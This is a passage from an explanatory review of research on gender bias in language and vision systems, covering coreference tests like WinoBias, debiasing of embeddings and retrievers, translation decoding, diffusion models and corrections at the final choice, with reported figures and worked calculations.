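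Kumar and colleagues then put one sentence before each blank. For example, the added sentence might use "her" for a mechanic's customer, while the blank referred to the mechanic. The customer's gender is not evidence of the mechanic's, but the models became more likely to choose "she" for the mechanic. The correlations with stereotypes disappeared in nearly every case, and in most models the pronoun in the added sentence became the best predictor of the answer.

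A correlation measured on isolated sentences, such as the 0.6 in Ganguli and colleagues' experiment, may therefore not hold in a conversation or a longer document. Context doesn't make the models fair, since they replaced one irrelevant clue with another. In a generated story, a manager's gender might depend partly on the other characters.

The results of studies that leave the gender open also depend on how neutral answers are counted. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and Gemini 1.5 Flash used "she" in more than 45% of their completions about female-dominated occupations and "he" in less than 4%. "She" therefore made up more than 90% of the uses of "he" or "she", a much stronger skew than the 45% figure suggests.

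A related test without pronouns used the most recent commercial models in these studies. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) gave ten models short phrases in the style of a child's writing, such as one about a favourite doll or action figure, and asked them to imagine the writer's name, age and gender. They tested the models between May and July 2026.

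Each model's score ranges from 0 (always followed the stereotype) to 1 (always went against it). The table shows four of the ten models.

| Model | Phrases stereotypical of girls | Phrases stereotypical of boys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

Qwen3.6 never attributed a "boyish" phrase to a girl but often attributed a "girlish" one to a boy, so it leaned towards boys overall. Mistral Small 4 leaned towards girls. Three models leaned significantly towards boys, two towards girls, and five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, showed no significant difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the two that leaned towards girls, but its lean was no longer significant when Bolzoni and Capraro left out the few phrases that stated the writer's gender.

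A model can stereotype even when a test finds no significant difference. GPT-5.5 followed the stereotype in roughly nine out of ten answers for both kinds of phrase, so its errors about girls and boys would largely cancel out in an average. It would look neutral in a test that reported only the overall balance, even though it would nearly always mistake a girl who wrote about action figures for a boy.

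## Experiments that replace one component of a coreference system

Changing a pronoun in a sentence can show that a program relies on gender, but not which part of the program is responsible. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution: Evaluation and Debiasing Methods* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) investigated this by changing the inputs of two coreference systems, retraining them after each change and giving them the same test. The results are the most direct evidence of where the skew enters.

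### The WinoBias test

The WinoBias test has 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations. Unlike Winogender, it puts two occupations in each sentence, one mostly male and one mostly female according to US employment figures. The sentences are split evenly between the two types.

| Type | Example | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" | Knowledge of why people hire secretaries |
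| 2 | "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient" | Grammar, since "him" can't be the person doing the telling |

Both examples are stereotypical, because the pronoun matches the majority gender of the occupation it refers to. With "she" and "her" instead, they would be anti-stereotypical. Occupations are divided at 50% women, so salespeople (48%) and managers (43%) count as male occupations, just as carpenters (2%) do. The results therefore average over strong and very weak stereotypes.

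Zhao, Wang and colleagues measured performance with F1, as Gautam and colleagues later did. The formula combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a text has ten correct links and a system makes eight, six of them correct. Its precision is 6 out of 8 (75%), its recall is 6 out of 10 (60%), and its F1 is 66.7. The gap is the F1 on stereotypical sentences minus the F1 on anti-stereotypical ones. A system that ignored gender would have a gap near zero, however well it performed overall.

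The table shows the results on the development half of the sentences for the rule-based Stanford program, a feature-based statistical system from 2013 and a neural system from 2017. (Some gaps differ by 0.1 from the scores beside them because of rounding.)

| System | Type 1, stereotypical | Type 1, anti-stereotypical | Type 1 gap | Type 2 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 76.7 | 37.5 | 39.2 | 21.3 |
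| Feature-based | 66.7 | 56.0 | 10.6 | 15.7 |
| Neural | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 | 13.5 |

The grammatical clues in Type 2 sentences roughly halved the gap for the rule-based and neural systems. The feature-based system had a wider gap on Type 2 than on Type 1, although the clues should make Type 2 sentences easier.

### Gender in the training data

The feature-based and neural systems both learned from OntoNotes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that more than 80% of the entities referred to with a gendered pronoun in that corpus are male. They also found that mentions of men were more than twice as likely as mentions of women to contain a job title, based on a list of over 900 titles.

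The two figures compound each other. If men are mentioned four times as often as women, and mentions of men are twice as likely to include a job title, then men outnumber women eight to one among mentions with job titles, and women make up about 11%. This estimate is rough because the 80% figure counts entities and the other counts mentions, but it suggests that training on OntoNotes rarely exposes a system to a woman described by her job.

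### Four changes to the inputs

Zhao, Wang and colleagues anonymised names, so that "Barack Obama" became "E1 E2" throughout a document, mainly to prepare for training on gender-swapped data. Without this step, swapping would have turned "John went to his house" into "John went to her house". Online workers rewrote gendered expressions for the opposite gender, and the researchers turned the edits into rules, such as replacing "mother" with "father". They applied the rules to every document and trained the systems on the original and swapped versions together.

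The other two changes affected resources outside OntoNotes. For the neural system, they used word embeddings debiased with a 2016 method that removes the gender component from words that should be neutral, such as "programmer". For the feature-based system, they made the masculine and feminine counts equal for every noun in Bergsma and Lin's list. This raised the text share for "manager" from 5.18% to 50%.

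The table shows the gaps after each combination of changes. "Cleaned resource" means the debiased embeddings for the neural system and the balanced counts for the feature-based one.

| Version | Neural, Type 1 | Neural, Type 2 | Feature-based, Type 1 | Feature-based, Type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.6 | 13.5 | 10.6 | 15.7 |
| Names anonymised | 21.3 | 16.1 | 9.1 | 13.5 |
| Names anonymised, cleaned resource | 7.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
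| Names anonymised, swapped data | 5.9 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 9.6 |
| All three | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

In the feature-based system, the noun counts caused nearly all of the Type 1 gap. Balancing them reduced the gap from 9.1 points to 0.2, while swapped training data reduced it only to 7.7. This is strong evidence that women's low share in text directly affects the predictions of a system that uses the counts. Balancing also erased useful information, such as that a wife is nearly always "she", yet the system's score on ordinary OntoNotes text fell by only 0.1.

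The neural system had at least two important sources of skew, since either the debiased embeddings or the swapped data alone removed most of the gap. With all the changes, its score on Type 1 stereotypical sentences fell from 76.0 to 63.9, while its score on anti-stereotypical ones rose from 49.4 to 62.8. The average of the two hardly changed, because the stereotype had helped the system on the first set about as much as it had hurt it on the second.

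### How the sources combine

In the neural system, the effects of debiased embeddings and swapped data are closer to multiplicative than additive. With anonymised names, the Type 1 gap was 21.3 points. Debiased embeddings alone removed 13.4 points, leaving 37% of the gap, and swapped data alone removed 15.4, leaving 28%. These reductions add up to 28.8 points, more than the whole gap. If each change instead removed a fixed proportion of whatever gap remained, the two together would leave about 10%, or 2.2 points, compared with the measured gap of 1.1 points.

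In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) used a different test on the same neural system and found much the same. They took simple sentences such as "The doctor ran because he is late" and compared how strongly the system linked the occupation to "he" and to "she". Debiased embeddings reduced the average difference in scores by 32%, swapped data by 66% and the two together by 83%. If each had removed the same proportion in combination as it did alone, the combined reduction would have been 77%. Lu, Wu and colleagues did not anonymise names, so the combined effect doesn't depend on that step.

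The sources of the skew overlap, so the embeddings' share of it has no single value. Debiasing the embeddings removed 13.4 points of skew when the training data was unchanged, but only 4.8 when the data was already gender-swapped.

The experiments also can't show that skew grows from one stage to the next, because the embeddings and the training documents are separate inputs to one model rather than successive stages. The gap measures the difference in a system's performance between two sets of sentences, so it doesn't show whether women's share of the output is above or below their share of the text.

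Small differences in the table may be noise. The unmodified feature-based system had a Type 1 gap of 10.6 points on the development half of WinoBias but 4.6 on the final test half. The main result for the neural system was more consistent between the two halves. On the test half, all three changes together reduced its gap from 27.2 points to 2.1.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues left the rule-based program unchanged because it can't be retrained. Someone could still remove "manager" from its list of male words, if the word is there, and repeat the test. This would be the simplest way to investigate why the program never linked "she" to a manager.

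### Ordinary text

Zhao, Wang and colleagues also found evidence against a large effect in everyday use. They swapped the genders in the OntoNotes development documents and tested systems trained on unswapped text with anonymised names. The neural system's F1 fell from 66.4 to 65.9, which was not significant, and the feature-based system's fell from 61.3 to 60.3. They conclude that systems often do not use gender when the text offers enough other clues. This fits the calculation with odds, in which clear context could outweigh a low text share.

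The small drops may still hide larger errors about people's jobs, because F1 covers every kind of link, including those between mentions of companies and places. If one link in fifty joined a gendered pronoun to a job title, a system could lose a quarter of those links and its recall would fall by only half a point. However, the swapping rules made some mistakes, which may have caused part of the drops.

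### Whether cleaning an early component helps later ones

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether developers can remove a skew from embeddings once and then reuse the cleaned embeddings everywhere. They made many sets of embeddings, some less biased than usual and some more, and used them to train the 2017 neural coreference system. They scored each set's bias by how close words for men and women were to words for subjects such as careers and family, then compared that score with the system's gap on WinoBias.

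The two measures correlated moderately for embeddings made with word2vec but not for those made with fastText. In hate speech detection, the relationship was absent or changed direction between settings. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised developers to test finished systems directly instead of relying on measures of bias in the embeddings.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, traced much of the disagreement to the choice of words. The earlier study had used words for careers, family, maths and art both to change the embeddings' associations and to measure them, whereas WinoBias is about occupations such as nurse and carpenter. When Katô and Miyao used WinoBias's own occupations for both steps, the correlation with the gap was between 0.83 and 0.91 for both kinds of embeddings, compared with between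 −0.22 and 0.11 with the original words. The correlations for hate speech stayed low.

*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports the same problem with a different internal measure. That measure correlated strongly with a system's bias when both were measured on the same dataset, but not when the internal measure was computed on WinoBias instead.

Debiasing the embeddings may not be enough, even when the correlation is good. In Katô and Miyao's data, embeddings with a bias score of zero still led to a gap of about 10 F1 points, presumably because the system also learned from OntoNotes. Similarly, a gap of 7.9 points remained when Zhao, Wang and colleagues debiased the embeddings but not the training data.

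### When later training restores the skew

The embeddings in these experiments stayed fixed while the coreference system learned. Lu and colleagues also tested a 2016 neural system that adjusts its embeddings during training. Debiasing the embeddings before training reduced the final bias by only 15%. Debiasing them again afterwards reduced it further, which indicates that the system had relearned some of the bias from the training documents. But this second debiasing lowered accuracy by about three points, because the rest of the system had adapted to the old embeddings. When combined with swapped data, it also made the system favour women about as strongly as it had favoured men.

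Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found an even weaker effect in RoBERTa, a language model. They altered the model's internal biases and then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, for particular tasks. One task was to identify people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed. However strongly they debiased the model, the fine-tuned version was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she".

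The fine-tuning data predicted the final bias better than the original model did, but changing that data didn't help much either. When Steed and colleagues removed biographies to represent men and women more evenly in each occupation, the pattern of bias stayed almost the same. Balancing the numbers doesn't change the wording, so biographies of female surgeons may still differ from those of male surgeons in ways a classifier can use. Gender-swapped data separates gender from occupation more effectively because it includes male and female versions of each passage.

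In a second task, detecting toxic comments, the initial training and the fine-tuning data could each produce the same bias. The fine-tuned RoBERTa model often mistook harmless comments containing words such as "gay" for toxic ones. Removing every such comment from the fine-tuning data left the overall pattern largely in place, since RoBERTa had already learned the associations from other text during its initial training. In a version without that training, removing the comments made the original pattern disappear, but even a few of them were enough to bring it back.

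Early changes sometimes survive later training. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes reducing a model's bias through an extra round of training on one or more tasks, then fine-tuning it on another task without further precautions. This worked in experiments on coreference, occupations and toxic language. The results may differ from those of Steed and colleagues partly because the extra round trained the model to be less biased at a task, while their debiasing method only edited its embeddings.

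Prompting gives a language model a task without changing the model. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families on WinoBias, first without prompts, by comparing the probabilities of possible continuations, and then with prompts, by asking multiple-choice questions. For each occupation, they measured how much more often a model chose it with "he" than with "she". The results with and without prompts correlated at 0.94 or higher.

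These correlations compare occupations within a single model, so they show that the ranking persists, but they don't show that debiasing the model would debias its answers. The size of the bias can also change. On sentences with a clear answer, the average difference between "he" and "she" in Llama 3 8B fell from 27.7 to 7.3 percentage points with the multiple-choice questions.

### Retrieval systems

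In many current applications, a language model answers questions using documents that another program, the retriever, finds. Researchers can vary the retriever's bias without retraining the language model.

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, fine-tuned retrievers to favour documents about women to different degrees. They connected 20 of them to six language models and asked for one name in answer to questions such as who is a famous athlete. Their bias score runs from −1, when every result is a man, to 1, when every result is a woman. They describe the whole system with the equation

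output bias = s × retriever bias + language model's own bias + remainder

Here, s is the language model's sensitivity to the retrieved document. The output bias rose linearly with the retriever's bias for all six models.

For the largest model, Llama 405B, the original retriever had a bias of −0.25 and the whole system had a bias of −0.64. If every answer named one man or one woman, about 18% of the names were women's. The retriever needed a bias of 0.32 in favour of women to bring the system's bias to zero. A straight line between these two points puts the system's bias at about −0.36, or 32% women, with a neutral retriever. A neutral retriever would therefore have left a large skew, because the language model was itself skewed towards men.

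The same two points give a slope of about 1.1, so a change in the retriever's bias changed the output's bias by roughly the same amount. The output did not become all-or-nothing, even though each answer was a single name, probably because the evidence differed from question to question. If the retriever returns a document about a woman for 40% of the questions and the model follows the document each time, 40% of the answers are women.

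The models were less sensitive to the political leaning of documents, and changing the retriever could not make one additional model, Qwen 2 7B, politically balanced.

Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the approach to several documents at once. Each question had one suitable man and one suitable woman as possible answers. They set the probability that the document at each position would be about a woman, rather than retraining the retriever, then estimated how much each position affected the output.

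Suppose the first document has a weight of 0.5, the second has a weight of 0.2 and the language model's own bias is −0.2. If both documents are always about men, the output bias is −0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.9. The output bias is zero if the first document is about a woman 70% of the time, which gives it a bias of 0.4, and the second is about a woman half the time.

With four language models, this kind of equation predicted the bias of new combinations in 17 of 24 settings covering gender and politics. Some positions had negative weights, so more documents about women there led to fewer women in the answers. A developer who balanced the documents without testing the output could therefore make the skew worse.

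### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes down to whether later training can change the cleaned component.

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Could later training alter it? | Effect on the final bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, 2017 system | Word embeddings | No | Moderate |
| Katô and Miyao, coreference | Word embeddings | No | Strong |
| Kim and colleagues, gender | Retriever | No | Strong |
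| Lu and colleagues, 2016 system | Word embeddings | Yes | Weak |
| Steed and colleagues | Pre-trained language model | Yes | Very weak |

This pattern does not always hold, since the effects of the extra round of bias-reducing training survived fine-tuning. A fixed component does not guarantee success either, because the rest of the system may have learned the same association elsewhere. Still, if a developer balances the counts for "manager" in a feature-based system, they stay balanced because the system only looks them up, but a developer who debiases a language model and then trains it further has to test it again.

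## Experiments that compare a model's probabilities with its final choices

Researchers can measure how much skew a model's final choice adds by comparing the probabilities the model calculates with the answers it returns, leaving the model itself unchanged. If women's share of the probability equals their share of the answers, the final choice adds no skew. Swapping one component for another can show where a skew enters a system, but not how much the final choice adds.

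### Men and women in photographs

This line of work began with photographs. A year before the WinoBias test, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied a program that names the activity in a picture and the person doing it, such as a woman cooking. They used about 60,000 labelled pictures of 212 activities, some to train the program and the rest to test it. For each activity, they noted which gender was the majority in the training pictures and calculated

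amplification = majority's share of the predictions − majority's share of the training pictures

| Activity | Men in training pictures | Men in predictions | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 33% | 16% | 17 points |
| Serving | 40.2% | 12.2% | 28 points |
| Tuning | 87.8% | 100% | 12.2 points |

The score gives the same result as the earlier formula based on distance from 50%, unless the majority gender in the predictions differs from the majority in the training pictures. If women were 60% of the people in the training pictures and 30% in the predictions, this score would be −30 points, while the earlier formula would give +10.

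All three activities show sharpening, since men's share falls where they were the minority and rises where they were the majority. Raising the odds to a single power would not reproduce all three changes, because cooking would need a power of 2.3 and serving a power of about 5.

These are also extreme cases. The average amplification was 5.0 points, and only 45.75% of the activities showed any. Amplification averaged 7.2 points for activities in which one gender made up more than 70% of the training pictures. There were only about 60 test pictures per activity on average, so missing about seven women was enough for the program to make its predictions for tuning exclusively male.

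Zhao and colleagues looked only at the program's top choices, so the 5 points could come from skewed probabilities, the forced choice, or both.

### How much the forced choice adds

Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, measured amplification separately in the model's probabilities and in its final choices on the same task. For the probabilities, they added up what the model gave to each answer across all the pictures, so a picture with a 60% chance of showing a woman added 0.6 to the women's total and 0.4 to the men's, rather than counting entirely as "woman cooking". They then adjusted the probabilities as little as needed to bring each activity's male share close to its share in the training data, and measured both kinds of amplification again.

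| Average amplification | Original probabilities | Adjusted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| In the probabilities | 0.032 | −0.005 |
| In the top choices | 0.097 | 0.067 |

About a third of the original amplification was already in the probabilities. Removing that part lowered the amplification in the top choices by almost the same amount, 0.030, so the effects of the skewed probabilities and the forced choice are roughly additive. The remaining 0.067 is the best available estimate of what the forced choice adds on its own. On this task, the forced choice contributed about twice as much amplification as the skewed probabilities.

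The total amplification varies between models. Jia and colleagues' model amplified the skew by 0.097 in its top choices, nearly twice the 0.050 in the earlier experiment, although it was trained on the same collection and was almost as accurate. The proportions are therefore probably a better guide than the exact numbers.

The reason the probabilities were skewed at all is less clear. Training rewards a model for matching the shares in its data, so Jia and colleagues had expected the probabilities to match those shares. They noticed that the probabilities moved closer to 0 or 1 as the model began to overfit, or memorise its training pictures. They suspect that this overconfidence is one of the main causes of the skew, but they did not test the idea by changing the model's confidence.

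Overconfidence would also change how much of the skew comes from each step. Suppose ten photographs show a cook from behind, and a model gives each a 67% chance of showing a woman. The average probability matches the training share, but argmax labels all ten cooks as women, so the forced choice adds 33 points. If an overconfident model gives each photograph a 95% chance instead, the labels are the same, but the probabilities already contain 28 of those points and the choice adds only 5. A small gap between probabilities and choices can therefore mean that the probabilities already exaggerate the skew.

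### What photographs can't show

Forcing a program to choose a gender could easily matter more with text than with photographs, because a photograph usually shows what the person looks like, while a sentence about a manager may contain no hint of gender.

The program also made many mistakes that had nothing to do with gender. On Zhao and colleagues' measure, which requires both the right activity and the right label for a role in it, accuracy was about 24%. The pictures it labelled "cooking" therefore differed from the pictures of people cooking. If it mistook a man at a stove for a man repairing something, men's share of the people it labelled as cooks fell, even though it had recognised him as a man.

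Newer models can avoid choosing a gender when the question allows it. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tested four models that can answer questions about images, using pictures in which the person's gender was unclear. When asked what the person was doing, most of the models almost always used neutral words. When told to guess between male and female, all four classified hairdressers as male 88% to 97% of the time, although 92% of US hairdressers are women.

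A forced choice can evidently bring out a skew that doesn't show in free descriptions. But sharpening can't explain this skew if the starting point is the workforce, because it would have made the predicted hairdressers even more female. The models must have shifted towards men before or during the choice, and we can't tell which from their answers alone.

### Translation by sampling and by search

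Translation is a closer comparison with pronouns in text. A translation model calculates probabilities for the next word, given the original sentence and the words it has already produced. A system can sample each word from those probabilities or search for the most likely translation. Greedy search takes the most likely word at each step. Beam search keeps several of the most likely partial translations, extends them all and finally returns the one with the highest overall probability.

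In *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) compared the two methods on news translated from German to English. They measured recall, which for "she" is the proportion of its uses in the human translations that the system reproduced.

| Recall | Sampling | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| "She" | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| "Her" | 0.33 | 0.02 |

Beam search had higher recall than sampling for masculine pronouns. It also replaced "she" and "her" with masculine pronouns more often than sampling did, and it never replaced a masculine pronoun with a feminine one.

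The two systems had the same BLEU score, 16.2. BLEU measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Beam search normally produces much better translations than sampling, so Roberts and colleagues equalized the scores by training the beam-search system's model for only one pass through a third of the data, while the sampling system used a fully trained model. Otherwise, the difference in recall could have reflected a general difference in quality.

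With that control, the two systems differ in training as well as in how they choose words. "She" is less common than "he" in the training text, and Bachoc and colleagues found that models learn about small groups last. A barely trained model might therefore have missed most instances of "she" with either method of choosing words. The drop from 0.35 to 0.04 probably overstates the effect of search, though it is impossible to tell by how much.

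A second comparison avoids the problem by using one fully trained model throughout. Roberts and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1, which makes likely words even likelier, and then switched to beam search. As they did so, the model increasingly favoured the gender whose pronouns were more common in its training text, which was the masculine in translations from German or French into English.

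In translations from English into German, search increased the proportion of feminine-looking pronouns because "sie" was the common pronoun. "Sie" appears often because it can mean "she", "they" or, with a capital letter, "you". Search seems to increase the share of whichever words are already common, so it increases the share of words for men only where those are more common. This is better evidence than the recall figures that the choice itself amplifies a skew, although the effect is less dramatic.

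Sampling reduces the problem but makes the translations much worse. With the fully trained model, search achieved a BLEU score of about 30, 14 points higher than sampling. Few people would accept roughly half the BLEU score to get more varied pronouns, and even sampling missed about two-thirds of the instances of "she".

### Making translation faster

Companies often simplify translation models to save time, then check the result with BLEU. In *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation*, Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues (2021) tested whether this check misses a decline in how well the models translate sentences about women. They wrote short English sentences with unambiguous gender, such as "That physician is a funny lady!", and translated them into Spanish and German, which have masculine and feminine words for most occupations. Even the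 four commercial systems they tried on this example translated "physician" as "médico", the masculine form.

The table shows some of the results for German. "Averaged attention" means the model gives equal weight to all the words it has already written, instead of calculating how relevant each one is. "Rounded numbers" means the model stores its parameters less precisely.

| Version | BLEU | Correct for women in mostly male jobs | Correct for men in mostly male jobs |
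|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with beam search | 27.2 | 31.6% | 74.2% |
| Greedy search | 26.7 | 29.7% | 73.5% |
| Averaged attention | 27.1 | 23.9% | 75.3% |
| Rounded numbers | 26.1 | 24.6% | 71.3% |
| Several changes combined | 24.7 | 14.8% | 70.3% |

The combined version was five times as fast as the original. Its BLEU score fell by 9%, but its accuracy for women in mostly male jobs fell by 53%. In Spanish, a similar combination lowered BLEU by 6% and accuracy for these women from 41.7% to 29.5%. Accuracy for men in mostly female jobs also fell, from 52.3% to 36.7% in German, so the faster models relied more on stereotypes for both women and men.

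Averaged attention gives developers the clearest reason for caution. It lowered the BLEU score by a tenth of a point, which few would notice, but lowered accuracy for women in mostly male jobs by almost eight points.

Of these changes, only greedy search affected just the choice of words, and it did the least harm. In Spanish, it raised accuracy for women in mostly male jobs by a point. So most of the damage in Renduchintala and colleagues' experiment occurred earlier, when the simplified models calculated their probabilities. A plausible explanation is that a simplified model makes less use of a word like "lady" several places away and relies more on the occupation. The greedy search result doesn't contradict Roberts and colleagues, because they mainly compared search with sampling, and greedy search and beam search both look for likely translations.

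### Choosing translations by a quality score

Some systems generate many candidate translations and use a second program, called a quality metric, to choose among them. The metric predicts how highly a person would rate each translation. The final choice therefore depends on the gender skews of both the translation model and the metric.

In *Watching the Watchers*, Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) tested 11 such metrics on pairs of human translations that differed only in gender. When the English sentence didn't reveal the person's gender, most metrics scored the masculine version higher, although both were equally correct. They also tended to score gendered translations higher than neutral ones.

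Zaranis and colleagues then used two of the metrics to choose a translation from 50 candidates for each sentence, in six languages. They counted how often the chosen translation matched the feminine and masculine versions, and calculated the gap by subtracting the masculine matches from the feminine ones.

| Method | Gap |
|---|---|
| Greedy search, no metric | −45.67 |
| Older, smaller metric | −46.84 |
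| Newer, larger metric | −43.47 |

The older metric widened the gap by about one point, and the newer one narrowed it by about two. Both improved overall translation quality. Nearly all of the skew towards men was present without a metric, so re-ranking is a minor source of skew in this system.

A metric's preference on matched pairs does not predict its effect on the gap either. The newer metric favored masculine forms on those pairs more strongly than the older one did, yet it narrowed the gap. The candidates in a real list differ in many ways besides gender, so a metric that slightly favors masculine forms may still give a feminine translation the top score because the rest of the sentence is better. It is hard to conclude more from only two metrics.

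A metric can do more harm when it is used to select training data, because the next model learns from the filtered text. With a common cut-off of 0.8, the newer metric kept 75% of the masculine Italian translations and 63% of the feminine ones. This would shift the balance mildly, reducing the share of feminine translations from 50% to about 46%, or from 20% to about 17%.

### Sampling in newer language models

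*Exposing the Unsaid* (Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) points out that even when a chatbot samples its words, a word that never appears in its answers may have had a reasonable probability, because common settings discard all but the most likely words before drawing one. The researchers' tool therefore reads the probabilities directly. For the model Apertus-8B, they compared the probability that a graduate "wants to become a" doctor after women's names and after men's names. Women's names accounted for 40.7% of the combined probability and men's names for 59.3%, while the split for "lawyer" was almost even. A test that recorded only the top answer might not show how small these differences are.

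Diffusion language models, a newer type, start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They therefore have to choose which blanks to fill first as well as which words to use. The model that put a 66% probability on a female manager but made the manager female in only 21% of stories was a diffusion model. Che and colleagues trace the difference to two features of its default settings.

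At each step, the model draws a word for every blank, keeps only the words with the highest probabilities, and draws the rest again later. It is therefore more likely to keep "he" with a probability of 60% than "she" with a probability of 40%. Che and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the odds of the more likely pronoun by about 2.3, which would reduce the share of "she" from 40% to 22%.

The order in which the model fills in words also matters. It starts with the words it is most confident about, and in these stories those words tended to make a male character more likely by the time it reached the pronoun. The effect grew when the model worked faster by filling more blanks at once. In stories where its initial probabilities were close to even, the share of male characters rose from 55% when it filled one blank at a time to 80% when it filled four.

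Across 60 occupations, the default settings raised the odds to a power of about 1.8. For managers, that alone would have increased women's share from 66% to 77%, so the fall to 21% must come mainly from the shift towards men. Raising the temperature didn't solve the problem, because the model still discarded the less likely words.

In an ordinary language model, the choice made much less difference. When Che and colleagues sampled stories from Qwen2.5-7B, 78.6% of the main characters were women, and always taking the likeliest word raised this only to 81.7%. (An average over many occupations can hide changes in opposite directions, so some jobs may have changed more.)

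One reason the choice can matter so little is that a model may give one gender nearly all the probability before it chooses. *Generating the Modal Worker* asked four commercial models, at their default settings, for thousands of profiles of people in each of 41 occupations. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave every profile the same gender, while the more common gender accounted for 99% of GPT-4's profiles and 89% of Gemini 2.5's.

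In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, most of the profiles had the gender that is the minority in the real workforce, and 20 of these switches were towards women. For example, all four models described most chefs as women, although women are 23% of US chefs. The default settings may have removed some variety, so the near-total answers don't prove that the underlying probabilities were equally extreme.

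Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, ruled out that explanation in their own tests by drawing words directly from the models' probabilities. They repeatedly prompted four small open models about US and UK occupations. The gender shares from Qwen2.5-7B differed from US employment figures by an average of 13 percentage points, and from an even split by 31.

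They then trained the models with direct preference optimisation, a common method, on pairs of answers in which men and women were preferred equally often. In all four models, the average distance from an even split reached 50 points, the largest possible, so every occupation must have become entirely male or entirely female. In theory, evenly split preferences should have left the starting shares unchanged, so something else must have caused the shift, perhaps a small accidental difference between the men's and women's answers.

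*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) used models as stand-ins for people answering surveys. Models trained to follow instructions kept giving the same answer when prompted repeatedly for one person's response. Their error was less than half as large when they were prompted once to describe how people's answers would be distributed. Answers became less varied with each stage of post-training.

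This collapse can be avoided. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models' answers are more varied than the human answers they should resemble, and that training on example answers can correct both too little and too much variety. Preference training tends to reduce variety partly because the people rating answers often prefer conventional ones.

### Remedies at the final choice

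A developer who can't retrain a model can still change how it chooses words. The simplest way is to sample more freely, but this affects every word, not just those that reveal gender. In *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found that settings that made text more varied also produced more negative descriptions of people. They recommend that fairness studies report their decoding settings, since these can affect the results considerably.

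Zhao and colleagues instead put limits on the overall shares. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training pictures, so they required men to make up 28% to 38% of the predicted cooks. The program labelled all the pictures and checked men's share. If it was too low, the program slightly lowered the score for "woman cooking" in every picture and labelled them all again, for up to 100 rounds.

On the test pictures, the correction reduced average amplification by 40.5%, from 0.042 to 0.025. In a second task, recognising objects and the gender of the people near them, it reduced amplification by 47.5%. Accuracy fell by about a tenth of a percentage point in the first task and less in the second. The correction was far from complete, since men's share of the predicted cooks rose only from 16% to 20%. It also needs a large batch of pictures, so it wouldn't work for a user who submits one at a time.

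Jia and colleagues adjusted the probabilities, which removed less of the amplification (31%) from the top choices because the program still had to choose. Accuracy again fell by only a tenth of a point. This adjustment would be more useful in a pipeline that passes probabilities to the next component.

For invented characters, a better option is to sample only the gender. Che and colleagues draw a pronoun before the model writes anything else, place it where it is most likely to occur, and let the model fill in the rest as usual. With a target of 50% women, the results were within 1.4 percentage points of that, and at least 98% of the stories kept the chosen gender. The stories were also more fluent than before. Stating the gender in the prompt also met the target, but about 3% of stories then described the character's gender as unusual, compared with fewer than 0.5% normally.

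Jiang and colleagues trained a model to begin each answer with a hidden gender label, drawn in the target proportions. This reduced the average difference from US employment figures from 13 points to 9 for the larger Qwen model, but made almost no difference for the smaller one. Simply telling the larger model which percentages to follow increased the average difference to 23 points. A model that writes one answer at a time has no record of how many women its earlier answers described.

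### Correct totals and incorrect individuals

All of these methods aim for the right overall share, but reaching it can increase the number of people labelled wrongly. Suppose 100 pictures show 33 men and 67 women cooking, and a program labels only 16 of the men as men and everyone else as women, making 17 mistakes. To reach the correct total, it has to relabel 17 more people as men. Suppose it relabels the 17 people whose labels had the lowest confidence, and eight of them are men. The program now labels 33 people as men, but it still mislabels nine men and has also mislabelled nine women, for a total of 18 mistakes.

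Something similar probably happened in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, where the shares improved but accuracy didn't. Their penalty for "woman cooking" was the same for every picture, so it contained no new information about any of the people. They also assumed that the new pictures had the same shares as the training pictures. In photographs from a restaurant kitchen staffed mostly by men, a target of 33% would cause mistakes.

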